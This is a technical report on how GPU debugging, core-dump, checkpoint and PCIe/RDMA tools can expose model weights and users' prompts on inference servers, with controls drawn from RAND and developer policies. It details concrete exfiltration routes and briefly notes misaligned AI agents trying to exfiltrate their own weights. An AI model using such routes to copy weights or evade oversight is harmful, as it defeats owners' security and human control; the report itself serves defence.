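# GPU diagnostic and profiling tools as a path to reading model weights

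## Where model weights sit on a serving host, and who can reach them

Model weights are the numbers that a neural network learns in training. A large language model has hundreds of billions or more, and anyone who has them and knows the model's architecture (how its layers are arranged) can run the model. A company that sells access to a model loads the weights onto servers with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, and keeps them loaded for as long as it takes requests. Engineers call this serving, or inference.

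Engineers use several kinds of tools to find out why a serving machine has failed or slowed down. Debuggers stop a program and inspect its memory, profilers measure where the time goes, monitoring programs report temperatures and memory errors, and the manufacturer's tests check suspect GPUs. Many of these tools can read the memory that holds the weights, or reveal facts about the model in it. Operators therefore have to decide which tools to allow in production and who may use them, and every restriction makes some fault or slowdown harder to explain.

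Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites training costs of a reported $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with an estimated running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

### From encrypted storage to device memory

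The weights begin as files on disk, where encryption works well. RAND's benchmark for the second of its five security levels includes 256-bit encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a key management system. When a serving program starts, it obtains the key and decrypts the files into the memory of the host, meaning the server that holds the GPUs and the operating system it runs. The program then copies the decrypted weights into device memory, which is the memory on the GPU package. On data-centre GPUs this is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM.

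The weights are copied into device memory once. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes them as staying there for the whole life of the service. The GPU reads them on every pass through the model and never changes them. One deployment may answer millions of requests from the same copy, so a person with access to that memory can return to it repeatedly.

The weights are unencrypted in device memory. A GPU produces each token by multiplying the weights with numbers that represent the text so far, and its arithmetic units cannot multiply ciphertext. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) also state in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, their study of NVIDIA's confidential computing, that code and data must ultimately be plaintext in device memory at runtime.

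A GPU could in principle encrypt data before writing it to its memory cells and decrypt it when reading it back, as some server processors already do for main memory. Jain and colleagues argue that this would make every memory access prohibitively slow, though they give no measurements. NVIDIA's confidential computing restricts who can read GPU memory but doesn't encrypt the contents. Encrypting them would stop someone with a physical probe but not someone with a debugger, which reads memory through the GPU's normal path and would receive the data already decrypted.

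A raw copy of device memory is also fairly easy to interpret, because PyTorch, the most common framework for neural networks, and vLLM, a widely used serving engine, both place weights in large contiguous blocks in a predictable order. Jain and colleagues conclude that someone could work out where layers begin and what shape they have from the bytes alone. They propose scattering and shuffling the blocks, but do not claim to protect against anyone who controls the host's operating system or can read the table that maps the scattered pages. That group includes engineers with administrator rights on the host.

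### How large the weights are

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 1 TB of weights. Eight GPUs with about 180 GB of device memory each have about 1,440 GB in total, so each GPU can hold 125 GB of weights and have about 55 GB left for requests in progress. Eight of the older H100s, with 80 GB each, have only 640 GB in total, which is too little for the model at one byte per parameter but enough at four bits, when the weights take up 500 GB.

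An attacker may not need the full terabyte. RAND advises defenders to assume the weights will be copied at four-bit precision, since four-bit models still perform decently. It also warns that a quarter of the weights of a mixture-of-experts model (one that uses only some of its parts for any given token) might provide dangerous capabilities. It suggests planning for an effective size of at most a tenth of the real one. For the trillion-parameter model, that is at most 100 GB, less than a single GPU's share of the weights.

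The time needed to steal weights depends on the route used to copy them out. A network link of 100 gigabits per second carries 1 TB in 80 seconds. One interface that RAND sketches for researchers returns at most 400 KB an hour, so the same terabyte would take about 285 years. Another RAND illustration is looser, with a monthly quota of 1 GB per researcher and perhaps 50 accounts. At that quota, taking out 100 GB would take about eight years with one account, or two months for someone who controlled all 50. A cap on outbound traffic also doesn't prevent copying that bypasses the network, and 1 TB fits on one ordinary drive.

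### The layers around the GPU

GPUs and network cards both connect to the rest of the host over PCIe, the standard bus between a processor and its add-in devices. GPUs also exchange data with one another over NVLink, NVIDIA's faster direct connection, because a model split across eight GPUs has to pass intermediate results between them constantly.

The operating system controls the GPU through software called the driver, which allocates device memory and keeps each program out of the others' share. Root, the administrator account, can replace or reconfigure the driver and inspect any running program, so on an ordinary host root can reach anything in device memory. Many operators run the serving program in a container, which packages a program with its libraries but shares the host's operating system. A container can restrict the program inside it but gives no protection against root on the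 host.

In a rented data centre, the customer uses either bare metal or a virtual machine. On bare metal, the customer's operating system runs directly on the server, and the customer's root account is root on the host. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. The cloud provider controls the hypervisor, which creates the virtual machines on a server, assigns GPUs to them, and can normally read their memory. In both arrangements, the provider usually controls the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer on the motherboard for managing the server remotely, and always controls the building.

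Confidential computing aims to prevent the provider from reading the weights. The processor encrypts the memory of a confidential virtual machine (CVM) and shields it from the host and its administrators. In attestation, the hardware signs a report stating which firmware and mode a device is running, and a verifier checks the report. Gu and colleagues describe the adversary such a system has to withstand, who may control the hypervisor and the host's operating system, reach the GPU through the BMC, rewrite the GPU's firmware, or move the GPU from one virtual machine to another.

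The CVM has full privileges to configure the GPU, and Gu and colleagues note that compromising the CVM also undermines the GPU's protection. An engineer with root in the CVM is inside the trusted boundary and can use a debugger despite the encryption, unless the GPU's own mode disables the debugger. Assessing any diagnostic tool therefore requires knowing which side of the boundary it runs on. Jain and colleagues say that most inference today runs without confidential computing, though they give no count.

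### Who may hold diagnostic access

The people with a legitimate reason to run these tools sit at different layers, and they seldom work for one employer.

- On-call engineers answer alarms at any hour. They often hold root on the serving hosts, or can obtain it quickly, because a failed service may leave no time for approvals.
- Performance engineers run profilers against real traffic, since many slowdowns never appear on a test machine. They may also load code of their own next to the serving program.
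- The cloud provider's staff control the hypervisor, the BMC and the physical server. Jain and colleagues point out that the model's owner cannot audit them.
- Vendor repair staff bring the manufacturer's test programs and may take a card away. The host should be out of service by then, but whether its memory is empty depends on the procedure.
- An intruder with stolen credentials inherits the access of whoever lost them. RAND cites the 2022 breach of Okta, a company that manages logins for others: the attackers came in through one of Okta's own vendors and reached 366 companies.
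- AI agents with operator tools belong here too, since Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, class misaligned or compromised models that may try to exfiltrate themselves as a distinct form of insider threat, though their first draft has no controls specific to them.

RAND attributes a large portion of insider risk to people who make mistakes without meaning harm. With diagnostic tools, an engineer could make such a mistake by saving the memory of a crashed program to a shared disk for a colleague to look at, which would leave part of the weights in a place that nobody guards.

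### Three kinds of leak

A GPU diagnostic or profiling tool can expose the weights, the architecture or the users' data, and a control that stops one of these leaks may have no effect on the other two.

Someone stealing a model's weights has to copy them in bulk, because a summary of the weights cannot run the model. For a model with a trillion weights, this means moving hundreds of gigabytes, or at least a large fraction of that. Such a transfer takes time and shows up in traffic records, and a bandwidth limit can stop it. A tool that reports only totals, such as the number of bytes the GPU read in the last second, cannot reveal weights in any practical amount.

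A model's architecture, including the number of layers, their width, the number of experts and the numerical format, takes up perhaps two kilobytes, which would pass through a 400 KB-an-hour channel in 18 seconds. RAND chose to concentrate on weights partly because an architecture is small enough for an engineer to memorize, and many more people need to know it for their work. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the point to design know-how in general, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A profiler's display can reveal such know-how. A thief who steals the weights also needs the architecture to use them, although the structure of the weights may reveal it.

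Users' data passes through the same device memory. While the model writes a reply, the GPU holds the prompt and a working record of the conversation so far. A thousand-word prompt is about 6 KB of text, so a small fragment of copied memory can contain all of it. Because every request brings new private text, brief access repeated over months can harm users more than one large copy. Bandwidth limits sized for the weights will not protect this data. Only limits on who may read the memory and on what a tool records will help.

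### What the published security levels require

RAND based its five levels on interviews with 32 experts and defined each by the attacker that a system should be able to stop. The measures below are the most relevant to a serving host. Each level includes the measures from lower levels.

| Level | Attacker | Measures bearing on a serving host |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | Access control and access logs for weights |
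| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted storage with managed keys; logs of all sensitive interactions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No direct read access to weights, even for authorized users; at least two approvals for changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing for weights in use; hardware limits on output rate |
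| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Full network isolation except in production; security ahead of availability |

RAND's security levels address insider threats only from SL3 up. At SL3, RAND would allow 100 people to run arbitrary code against the weights under an output limit, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. It adds that popular software for debugging and interpretability research meets none of its conditions, because it provides full access to the weights. Read literally, SL3 rules out both an ordinary debugger and unrestricted root access on an ordinary serving host. SL5 explicitly puts security first, and RAND gives the example of a ban on connecting an external device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production fault.

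These numbers are judgements, and the experts disagreed about them. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. They agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the right next step, although in mid-2024 RAND considered it not yet ready for production. RAND also called for protection against physical attack, which confidential computing on GPUs did not offer at the time.

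That gap was still open in March 2026, when Thiergart and colleagues published their draft standard for SL5 and wrote that commercial threat models continue to exclude physical attacks. The draft places every system with direct access to the most sensitive models, including inference systems, in a "weight enclave" that runs only tested and signed code. It prohibits interactive coding in the enclave, so an engineer could hardly open an improvised debugging session. Sensitive operations on weights require two people, and vendors in the secure area require a continuous escort. The accelerator must be able to block the host's access to its memory, whatever privileges the host's administrator holds. The draft is version 0.1 and describes an air-gapped network that no developer is known to have built, so it shows where requirements are heading but is weak evidence of current practice.

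### What developers commit to

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' published policies, including those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and NVIDIA, and lists weight security as a common element. It defines weight security as measures against access by unauthorized actors. Diagnostic tools fit that definition badly because the on-call engineer is authorized to access the host, and it is still an open question what the tools on it should let that engineer read.

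Anthropic has published more detail than most. In May 2025 it described over 100 controls under its ASL-3 standard, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. They include two-party authorization for access to weights, lists of approved programs on staff machines, and limits on the bandwidth leaving the environments where weights reside, which address bulk copying. Two-party authorization covers a debugger session on a serving host only if such a session counts as access to weights.

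The commitment is part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2023) has since revised, reaching version 3.3 in May 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company commits to keep at least ASL-3 protections at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do, but will only "strive to advance" its recommendations for the industry. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that security must now cover insider threats and that the industry recommendation names RAND's SL4. SL4 includes confidential computing for weights in use, so that measure is part of the industry recommendation rather than the company's own commitment.

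The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier developers at roughly SL3, though this is an outside estimate, not an audit. The estimate is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of SL3 wherever engineers still have unrestricted root access to serving hosts. It is also unclear what the next level would cost in practice. IAPS's *After Mythos*, a policy paper on national security and frontier AI, asks the US government to help launch a small secure-inference pilot to find out.

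## Debuggers, core dumps and checkpoint tools that copy GPU memory

A debugger lets an engineer read a running program's memory, which on a serving host includes the weights. A core dump saves that memory to a file when the program fails, and a checkpoint saves it so that the program can resume later. Copying weights with these tools requires a certain privilege on the host and, in some cases, a setting chosen before the serving program started, but it doesn't require a security flaw.

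### Attaching a debugger to a running model

CUDA-GDB is the debugger for CUDA, NVIDIA's software platform for programming its GPUs. It extends GDB, the standard Linux debugger, so that an engineer can debug a program's CPU and GPU code in one session. According to NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB* manual, an engineer can also attach it to a program that is already running and have the same features as if they had started the program under the debugger.

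The engineer can set a breakpoint, a place in the code where execution stops. When one GPU reaches it, every GPU doing CUDA work on the host stops too, unless the program's configuration limits it to particular GPUs. A model spread over eight GPUs then stops serving requests until the engineer resumes it. Monitoring response times should therefore reveal an unauthorized debugging session on a busy host, but probably not on one taken out of service with the weights still loaded.

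During the pause, the engineer can read and change the GPU's registers (small stores next to its arithmetic units) and its shared, local, constant and global memory. Shared memory serves a group of threads, local memory belongs to a single thread, and constant memory holds values that stay fixed while a GPU function runs. Global memory makes up nearly all of device memory and contains the weights. If an operator leaves debugging information out of the serving program, this removes only the names of variables. The debugger can still read any address, and the weights are in the predictable layout that Jain and colleagues described.

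Linux controls debugging through a facility named ptrace. NVIDIA notes that some distributions by default stop a debugger from attaching to a running program. The engineer then needs root, or the system setting ptrace_scope at zero, which lets ordinary users attach to programs running under their own account. Only root can lower the setting, but the change applies to every user until the next restart, or permanently if the administrator writes it into a configuration file. Linux also divides root's authority into separate "capabilities", and a program with CAP_SYS_PTRACE can debug others without the rest of root's powers. To establish who can debug a serving program, a reviewer therefore needs to know who has root, the value of ptrace_scope, the account that the program runs under, and which containers hold CAP_SYS_PTRACE.

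CUDA-GDB also works remotely, through a server program on the serving host that accepts a network connection from a debugger on another machine. Whatever the engineer reads leaves the host over that connection. GDB's remote protocol has no authentication of its own, so an open debugging port may give the same access to anyone who can reach it.

Another setting, CUDA_DEVICE_WAITS_ON_EXCEPTION, lets a program run normally until an exception occurs, then makes it wait for someone to attach a debugger. An exception is an error that the GPU detects while running code, such as an attempt to read an address outside the program's memory. Kaichao You explains in *CUDA Core Dump*, a guide that the vLLM project published in August 2025, that the GPU stops immediately and its full memory stays intact. The setting writes no file, so reading the weights still requires the privilege to attach. However,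 the failed host keeps the weights and its users' conversations in memory until an engineer attends to it, and it serves nobody during that time.

### What a GPU core dump contains

A GPU core dump is a file that records the state of a GPU program at a crash or on request. NVIDIA leaves both kinds switched off by default. Someone can obtain a dump in several ways, which need different privileges:

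- **On an exception.** Whoever controls the serving program's start-up configuration can enable this with an environment variable, CUDA_ENABLE_COREDUMP_ON_EXCEPTION. It needs no root.
- **On request, while the program runs.** A second variable, CUDA_ENABLE_USER_TRIGGERED_COREDUMP, makes each CUDA program open a pipe, a special file that passes data between programs. Any user with permission to write to the pipe can trigger a dump, without the right to attach a debugger.
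- **From a debugger.** This needs the privilege to attach. Since CUDA 12.7 the program can continue afterwards.
- **From the program's own code.** Since CUDA 12.1 a program can switch dumps on through the driver's programming interface, so a search of the environment variables cannot prove that they are off.
- **From Compute Sanitizer,** NVIDIA's tool for finding memory errors, which can write a dump when it detects one.

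By default, the dump includes everything the program holds on the GPU: all four kinds of memory, the registers and the compiled GPU code. Kaichao You says a full dump for a large model would take hundreds of gigabytes and calls it impractical. NVIDIA's default is also to end the program afterwards, which triggers a separate dump of the program's host memory. That memory may contain prompts, and perhaps copies of weights left over from loading. The operating system determines where the host dump is saved, so it may be in a different directory from the GPU dump.

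The GPU dump goes to the program's working directory unless the operator specifies another location. The operator can also stream it through a pipe or into another program, so it need never exist as a file on the host. Anyone who obtains the file can open it with CUDA-GDB on a machine without a GPU. On a host in confidential computing mode, NVIDIA supports GPU core dumps only in CC-DevTools, the developer setting.

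Performance, like security, is a reason to keep GPU core dumps off in production. NVIDIA warns that enabling them can slow a program even if no exception occurs, because the GPU has to do extra checking. Kaichao You advises against enabling them in production and recommends waiting until an engineer can reproduce the fault. Out-of-memory errors, hardware errors and failed NVLink accesses do not trigger a dump, so forbidding dumps does not make those faults harder to diagnose.

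### The flags that keep weights out of a dump

Kaichao You recommends flags that leave most of the memory out of the core dump, so that it is small and quick to write. The flags are also a security control because they exclude global memory, which holds the weights. The operator lists them in the environment variable CUDA_COREDUMP_GENERATION_FLAGS.

| Part of the dump | Flag that leaves it out | What it can reveal |
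|---|---|---|
| Global memory | skip_global_memory | The weights and users' conversations |
| Shared memory | skip_shared_memory | Fragments of weights and intermediate results |
| Local memory | skip_local_memory | Private variables of individual threads |
| Constant memory | skip_constbank_memory | Inputs to GPU functions, including sizes and addresses |
| Compiled GPU code | skip_nonrelocated_elf_images, which removes only one of two copies | How the operator's own GPU functions work |
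| Registers | None | Values in use at that moment |
| Host memory, in a separate file | skip_abort | Prompts and other data of the serving program |

A dump with all the memory flags set still contains sensitive material in the registers and compiled code. An H100 has about 35 MB of registers, so they can hold at most 0.03% of one GPU's 125 GB share of the trillion-parameter model. The compiled code is a greater concern for a company that writes its own GPU functions, since an engineer can extract it from the dump and disassemble it to learn how those functions are designed.

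Kaichao You advises against skip_abort, which avoids a dump of host memory by keeping the program running after the GPU dump. In his experiments, it could make the program ignore a memory error and continue with corrupted data. An operator can instead prevent the host memory dump through the operating system's settings.

The reduced dump is still useful for debugging. In one case that Kaichao You describes, vLLM failed on a new model, GLM-4.5V, with an error message that pointed at the wrong component. The dump identified the GPU function responsible, which was enough to fix the fault. A follow-up by Kaichao You, *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code*, describes triggering a dump of a program stuck in an endless loop and finding the exact line, with no global memory in the file. However, an engineer can't use a reduced dump to inspect the data that caused an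 error. For harder faults, Kaichao You recommends reproducing the problem in a small example and examining that with Compute Sanitizer. An operator can do this on a test machine with made-up weights, provided the fault recurs there.

The flags can fail to work, likely because of a change in software version. Up to CUDA 12.5, the flag that left out global memory also left out constant memory. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the debugger's programming interface state that constant memory has had its own flag since 12.6, so an older configuration may save constant memory after an upgrade. The 13.2 edition of NVIDIA's *CUDA-GDB* manual lists the new flag but still describes the older one as covering both kinds of memory, so setting both is safer. CUDA 13.0 also removed an earlier setting for "lightweight" dumps, and an operator who relied on it and upgraded without adding the flags could start producing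 full dumps again.

A user in an NVIDIA forum thread, *Cuda core dump does not work properly when many device assert happens*, reported a more serious failure. With all the memory flags set on an H100, the log still showed about 60.7 GB of global memory being written to the file. The user could not explain this, but an old driver is a plausible cause. The user had version 535, from the CUDA 12.2 generation, and NVIDIA began directing users to these flags in CUDA 12.5. In another thread, *running compute-sanitizer with memcheck tool with command line*, a user noted that Compute Sanitizer did not support the variable used to set these flags.

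An operator can check the flags by triggering a dump on a test host with the production driver and the progress log on. In Kaichao You's correctly reduced dump, the log recorded 0 bytes of global memory. The operator can also check the file size. Compression makes the file smaller but does not remove the weights. An option introduced in CUDA 13.3 saves only the parts of the program that failed, but on a serving host those normally include the weights.

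The flags protect against accidents, but anyone who can edit the start-up configuration can remove them, so they protect against a malicious insider only if someone else has to approve the change. An operator who wants RAND's SL3 rule of two approvals to cover core dumps has to treat this configuration as sensitive code.

### A one-terabyte model at the moment of a crash

Suppose the trillion-parameter model from earlier is running on its eight 180 GB GPUs, and the serving program has reserved nearly all the memory not used by the weights. The table gives each file's size and the time to move it over a 10-gigabit-per-second link at full speed. The 1 GB for the reduced dump is a deliberately generous assumption.

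| What the file contains | Size | Time at 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| All device memory on eight GPUs | up to 1,440 GB | 19 minutes |
| The weights alone | 1,000 GB | 13 minutes 20 seconds |
| All device memory on one GPU | up to 180 GB | 2 minutes 24 seconds |
| Eight dumps without any of the four kinds of memory | 1 GB | under 1 second |

Leaving global memory out of a dump makes it more than a thousand times smaller. The difference also makes it easy to monitor whether the flags were applied, because a 180 GB file in a crash directory cannot be a reduced dump.

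Serving engines commonly run a separate process for each GPU, so an exception in one process may produce a dump of only that GPU's memory. If the model is split across eight GPUs, the dump contains an eighth of the weights. Because the weights stay fixed, dumps from different GPUs on different days could together contain the whole model, even though no single dump does. Deleting old dumps therefore matters as well as limiting the size of each.

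A limit on traffic leaving the data centre does not apply to a dump written to storage inside it. The direction of traffic is more informative there, because a serving host reads hundreds of gigabytes from storage when it loads a model but seldom has a reason to write that much back.

### How dumps reach people who should not have them

Weights are most likely to leak through a core dump during ordinary debugging. For example, a serving program crashes several times a week, and the engineers enable dumps to find out why. The program runs in a container, and the platform deletes the container's files when it fails, so the first dumps are lost. Kaichao You's guide suggests saving dumps to persistent storage to avoid this. The engineers choose a directory that the whole team can read, and somebody leaves out the flags, or an old driver ignores them. The next crash writes unencrypted weights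 to the shared directory, and the backup system copies them again.

This scenario is reconstructed from documented defaults and advice, not from a reported incident. Each decision in it is reasonable for someone trying to fix a crash, and none requires root. But the resulting dump bypasses the protections on the original weight files. Those files are encrypted with keys held in a managed system that records each use, while any account with access to the crash directory can open the dump.

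Support requests carry a similar risk, because a vendor's engineer asks for diagnostic files and the customer attaches whatever the crash produced. In the forum thread about Compute Sanitizer, the user attached a status report on the GPU and a small program that reproduced the fault. Those files were harmless, but attaching a full dump would send weights to another company or publish them. A dump of one GPU is too large for most ticket systems, so the customer's engineer might upload it elsewhere and share a link, which takes it further from the operator's control.

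A support ticket often doesn't need a core dump. The progress log that Kaichao You recommends turning on records which GPU function failed and the type of exception in a few lines of text. An engineer can send those lines first, after checking whether the function's name reveals anything confidential.

### Checkpoints put device memory into host memory and files

A checkpoint suspends a program so that the operator can resume it later, on the same host or another one. Operators use checkpoints to recover from failures, free a GPU for more urgent work, and start programs faster. Finn writes in *Reverse-engineering NVIDIA's cuda-checkpoint for faster cold starts* that his inference company, Doubleword, used them to start a serving engine up to 70 times faster. A ban on checkpoints can therefore be a real disadvantage in production.

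The usual checkpoint tool on Linux is CRIU (Checkpoint/Restore in Userspace), an open-source program that saves another program's ordinary memory, threads and open files. GPU memory lies outside the program's normal address space, so CRIU handles it with plugins that rely on each manufacturer's software, according to its *GPU Checkpointing* page. For NVIDIA GPUs, that software is a utility called cuda-checkpoint.

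When an operator suspends a program, the driver blocks new GPU work and lets submitted work finish. It then copies device memory into host memory and releases the GPU, as NVIDIA describes. The copy is unavoidable because suspension is meant to free the GPU for other programs, and the data has to be kept somewhere in the meantime. The weights are then part of the suspended program's ordinary memory. CRIU saves that memory, including the weights, to files, as it would for a program that had never used a GPU.

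Stoyanov, Spišaková and colleagues (2025), in *CRIUgpu*, measured the combined process by checkpointing a program while it trained the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on one H100. The snapshot was about 56 GB, of which 97% was GPU memory. It took 77 seconds to make, including 47 seconds to write to disk, and 39 seconds to restore. A training program's memory holds more than weights, but a checkpoint of a serving program would save its GPU memory in the same way.

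A snapshot can be more useful to a thief than the weights alone because it also includes the running program that uses them. Stoyanov and colleagues could restore a snapshot only on a machine with the same type and number of GPUs. A thief with a matching machine and the program's supporting files might not have to work out the model's architecture. Operators should therefore encrypt snapshots at least as carefully as the original weight files.

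The suspended program is exposed even if nobody saves its memory to a file. Finn found that it disappears from nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's standard status tool, although the weights are still on the host. An inventory that lists only programs using a GPU would miss it. Many Linux systems move idle memory to disk when memory runs short, so some of the weights could end up there. Finn also changed a number in the suspended memory, and the GPU used the altered value after the restore. An intruder with the same access could therefore tamper with weights as well as read them.

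NVIDIA's *CUDA Checkpointing* documentation describes an option that bypasses host memory. The program that requests the checkpoint gets access to all of the suspended program's device memory and can copy it to any storage it chooses. The documentation lists no special privilege for this or for an ordinary checkpoint. Finn reports that reading the suspended copy from outside the program requires the same privilege as debugging, either CAP_SYS_PTRACE or ptrace_scope set to zero. Operators should test which accounts can start a checkpoint rather than infer it from the documentation. NVIDIA now includes checkpointing in cuda.core, its Python library, which makes it easier to use.

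The time it takes to copy GPU memory offers little protection. Finn measured a copy rate to host memory of about 3 GiB per second on a consumer GPU, and about 15 GiB per second after tuning. At the slower rate, copying one GPU's 125 GB share of the trillion-parameter model would take about 40 seconds. Models that span several GPUs were harder to checkpoint in early 2025, when Stoyanov and colleagues wrote that cuda-checkpoint did not yet support NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication between GPUs. They expected a later driver to add that support, so the limitation is not a reliable defence.

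### Shared memory handles and AMD's tools

CUDA also lets one program give another program on the same host direct access to its device memory. The first program creates an inter-process memory handle, a short piece of data that identifies a block of memory, and passes it to the second, which can then read and write the block. Engineers use these handles to share one copy of the weights between processes or to pass intermediate results without copying them.

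The receiving program needs access to the GPU but not root or the right to debug. However, the program that owns the memory has to create the handle, so an outsider cannot use this route unless the serving program already shares its memory or somebody adds code that does. The most relevant controls are reviewing all code that runs inside the serving program, including plugins that performance engineers load, and limiting which other containers may use the same GPU. The review should also cover profilers, because Nsight Compute, NVIDIA's profiler for individual GPU functions, can copy device memory.

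AMD's debugger, ROCgdb, also extends GDB, and HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, has its own memory handles. AMD's plugin for CRIU saves device memory directly to checkpoint files, whereas NVIDIA's first copies it to host memory. AMD's privilege requirement is clearer than NVIDIA's. Stoyanov and colleagues report that AMD's driver accepts checkpoint requests only from the process that opened the GPU device, and only if that process holds CAP_CHECKPOINT_RESTORE or the much broader CAP_SYS_ADMIN. A reviewer can therefore start on an AMD host by listing the programs and containers that hold either capability.

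## Reading GPU memory from the host over PCIe

A debugger pauses the model and reads device memory with the driver's help. The host can also read that memory directly over PCIe while the model keeps serving requests. An operator cannot simply remove this access from an ordinary host, because the driver needs it to set up the GPU, and network cards use it for fast transfers.

### The three windows

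The rest of the host can access a GPU's registers and memory through base address register (BAR) windows. Each window is a range of addresses, and its BAR holds the address where the range begins. When the CPU reads an address in the range, the request goes over PCIe to the GPU, which returns the contents of a register or a piece of device memory. The CPU can write to these addresses in the same way.

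NVIDIA GPUs have three main windows. Their purposes in the table come from envytools' *PCI BARs and other means of accessing the GPU*, a community reference that mostly covers older hardware. The last column applies to Hopper and Blackwell GPUs running without confidential computing, a setting called CC-Off.

| Window | What it reaches | What root on the host can do in CC-Off |
|---|---|---|
| BAR0 | The registers that control the GPU (16 MB on an H100) | Read and change the GPU's settings, and reach device memory indirectly |
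| BAR1 | Device memory, including memory that programs use | Read and change whatever the window currently covers |
| BAR2 | Device memory again, mainly the driver's own control structures | Read and change those structures |

Gu and colleagues state that without confidential computing, administrators on the host can freely read and modify the registers and device memory through these windows. Root can therefore alter the weights as well as copy them. An ordinary account, or a container without extra privileges, gets only the mappings that the driver makes for it. CC-On, the full-protection setting, blocks most access through the windows.

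On bare metal, the customer's root account controls the windows. In a virtual machine, root inside the machine can use the windows of the GPUs assigned to it, and so can the provider's administrator. If the provider read the weights this way, the customer's logs would not record it, because the request never passes through the customer's operating system.

The windows still work after the serving program has ended. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (Wang and Oswald, 2024), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that GPUs have historically lacked the strict memory isolation of CPUs, which made them more vulnerable to the recovery of leftover data. An operator who stops the model for a repair therefore also has to make sure that device memory has been erased before anyone else gets access to the host.

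### Small windows and large memories

A window can be much smaller than the memory it gives access to, because software can change which part it shows. *PRAMIN aperture mechanism*, a page of the Linux kernel's documentation, describes a 1 MiB window inside BAR0 that can slide over all of device memory. When the GPU starts, it has no page tables, which translate the addresses that programs use into physical locations in memory. The driver needs the window to write these tables into device memory.

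The sliding window can start at any multiple of 64 KiB and covers addresses up to 1 TiB, several times the memory of a current GPU. The page describes GPUs up to Ampere, the generation before Hopper, and says the details may change. Gu and colleagues ran their experiments on H100s, and their statement about host administrators does not depend on this mechanism.

Reading one GPU's 125 GB share of the trillion-parameter model through a 1 MiB window would take about 119,000 window positions. Software can easily move the window that many times, and an intruder could copy the weights over days because they don't change. A slow copy of users' conversations would mix data from different moments, although a single window position could still contain a whole prompt.

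BAR1 normally works through page tables, so the driver can make scattered pieces of memory appear side by side in it. NVIDIA's guide for driver developers, *GPUDirect RDMA* (2026), gives BAR1's minimum size on the 2012 Kepler generation as 256 MB, of which the driver reserves 32 MB. It lists 16 GB or more for some data-centre GPUs. A contributor to a Phoronix forum explains that on AMD cards, either the host's firmware or the GPU driver can enlarge the window to cover all of the device's memory.

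A larger BAR window makes it easier to reach a lot of memory at once. Network cards benefit most because they can read only memory that is inside the window at the time. But the window's size doesn't affect who may use it, so a small window does not protect the weights from root. Some hosts have small windows because large ones can stop older motherboards from starting.

### GPUDirect RDMA

GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access) lets a network card or another PCIe device read and write GPU memory without passing the data through the CPU. Without it, data leaving a GPU goes first into host memory and then to the network card. According to NVIDIA's *MLNX_OFED GPUDirect RDMA*, the reason to use the direct path is that it avoids these extra copies and the CPU work they cause.

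Serving fleets move data between GPUs on different hosts for several reasons. A new host can receive its weights from one that already has them instead of waiting for storage. Some fleets process prompts on one group of hosts and generate the replies on another. The attention cache, the GPU's working record of a conversation, has to move between hosts before the reply can continue, and the user notices any delay. When a model is too large for one host, the hosts running it exchange intermediate results over the network for every token.

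Before a transfer, the program sends the network card's driver a request to prepare a block of GPU memory. That driver passes the request to NVIDIA's driver, which pins the memory, keeping the data at a fixed physical location and making it reachable through a BAR window. NVIDIA's driver returns the bus addresses, and the network card's driver gives them to the card. The card then reads from the GPU as it would from host memory. At its rated speed, a 400-gigabit network card could move 125 GB in 2.5 seconds.

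Enabling this path requires root. According to NVIDIA's *GPUDirect RDMA Peer Memory Client*, the nvidia-peermem module, which connects the GPU driver to NVIDIA's network cards, does not load automatically, so an administrator or a start-up script has to load it. The path may still be open without this module, because CUDA can also export device memory as a dma_buf, Linux's general mechanism for sharing memory between drivers. A reviewer therefore has to check for both.

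NVIDIA's driver normally lets a process pin only memory that it owns. Another user's program therefore cannot pin the weights, but any code running inside the serving program can. An older method, which NVIDIA has deprecated but still supports, identifies the memory by two tokens, and anyone who knows both can map the memory without further checks by the driver. One token is a random 64-bit number, so guessing it is impractical, but a program that logs it or passes it on can give others access.

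RDMA also lets another host read pinned memory without any program on the serving host having to respond. The network card accepts the request if the other host has a connection and presents the right key. A reviewer therefore needs to know which memory the serving program registers with the card. If it registers only the attention cache, remote hosts cannot read the weights this way, but they can still read users' conversations. If it registers the weights so that new hosts can copy them, any other connected machine with the key can copy them too.

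Access normally ends when the program frees the memory or exits, because NVIDIA's driver then notifies the other driver to stop using the memory. NVIDIA also offers persistent pins, for which it sends no such notification. With these, a network card may still have access after an operator draining the host ends the serving program.

GPUDirect RDMA also requires the host's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which addresses a device can reach, to be switched off or to pass addresses through unchanged.

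### GDRCopy and GPUDirect Storage

GDRCopy is an open-source NVIDIA library that uses the same pinning functions to give the CPU, rather than a network card, access to device memory. A program can then read and write that memory as if it were ordinary host memory. For small messages, this is faster than an ordinary CUDA copy. NVIDIA's *GDRCopy* page puts the overhead of a CUDA copy at 6 to 7 microseconds, while in its example measurements the CPU takes about 0.1 microseconds to write a few bytes.

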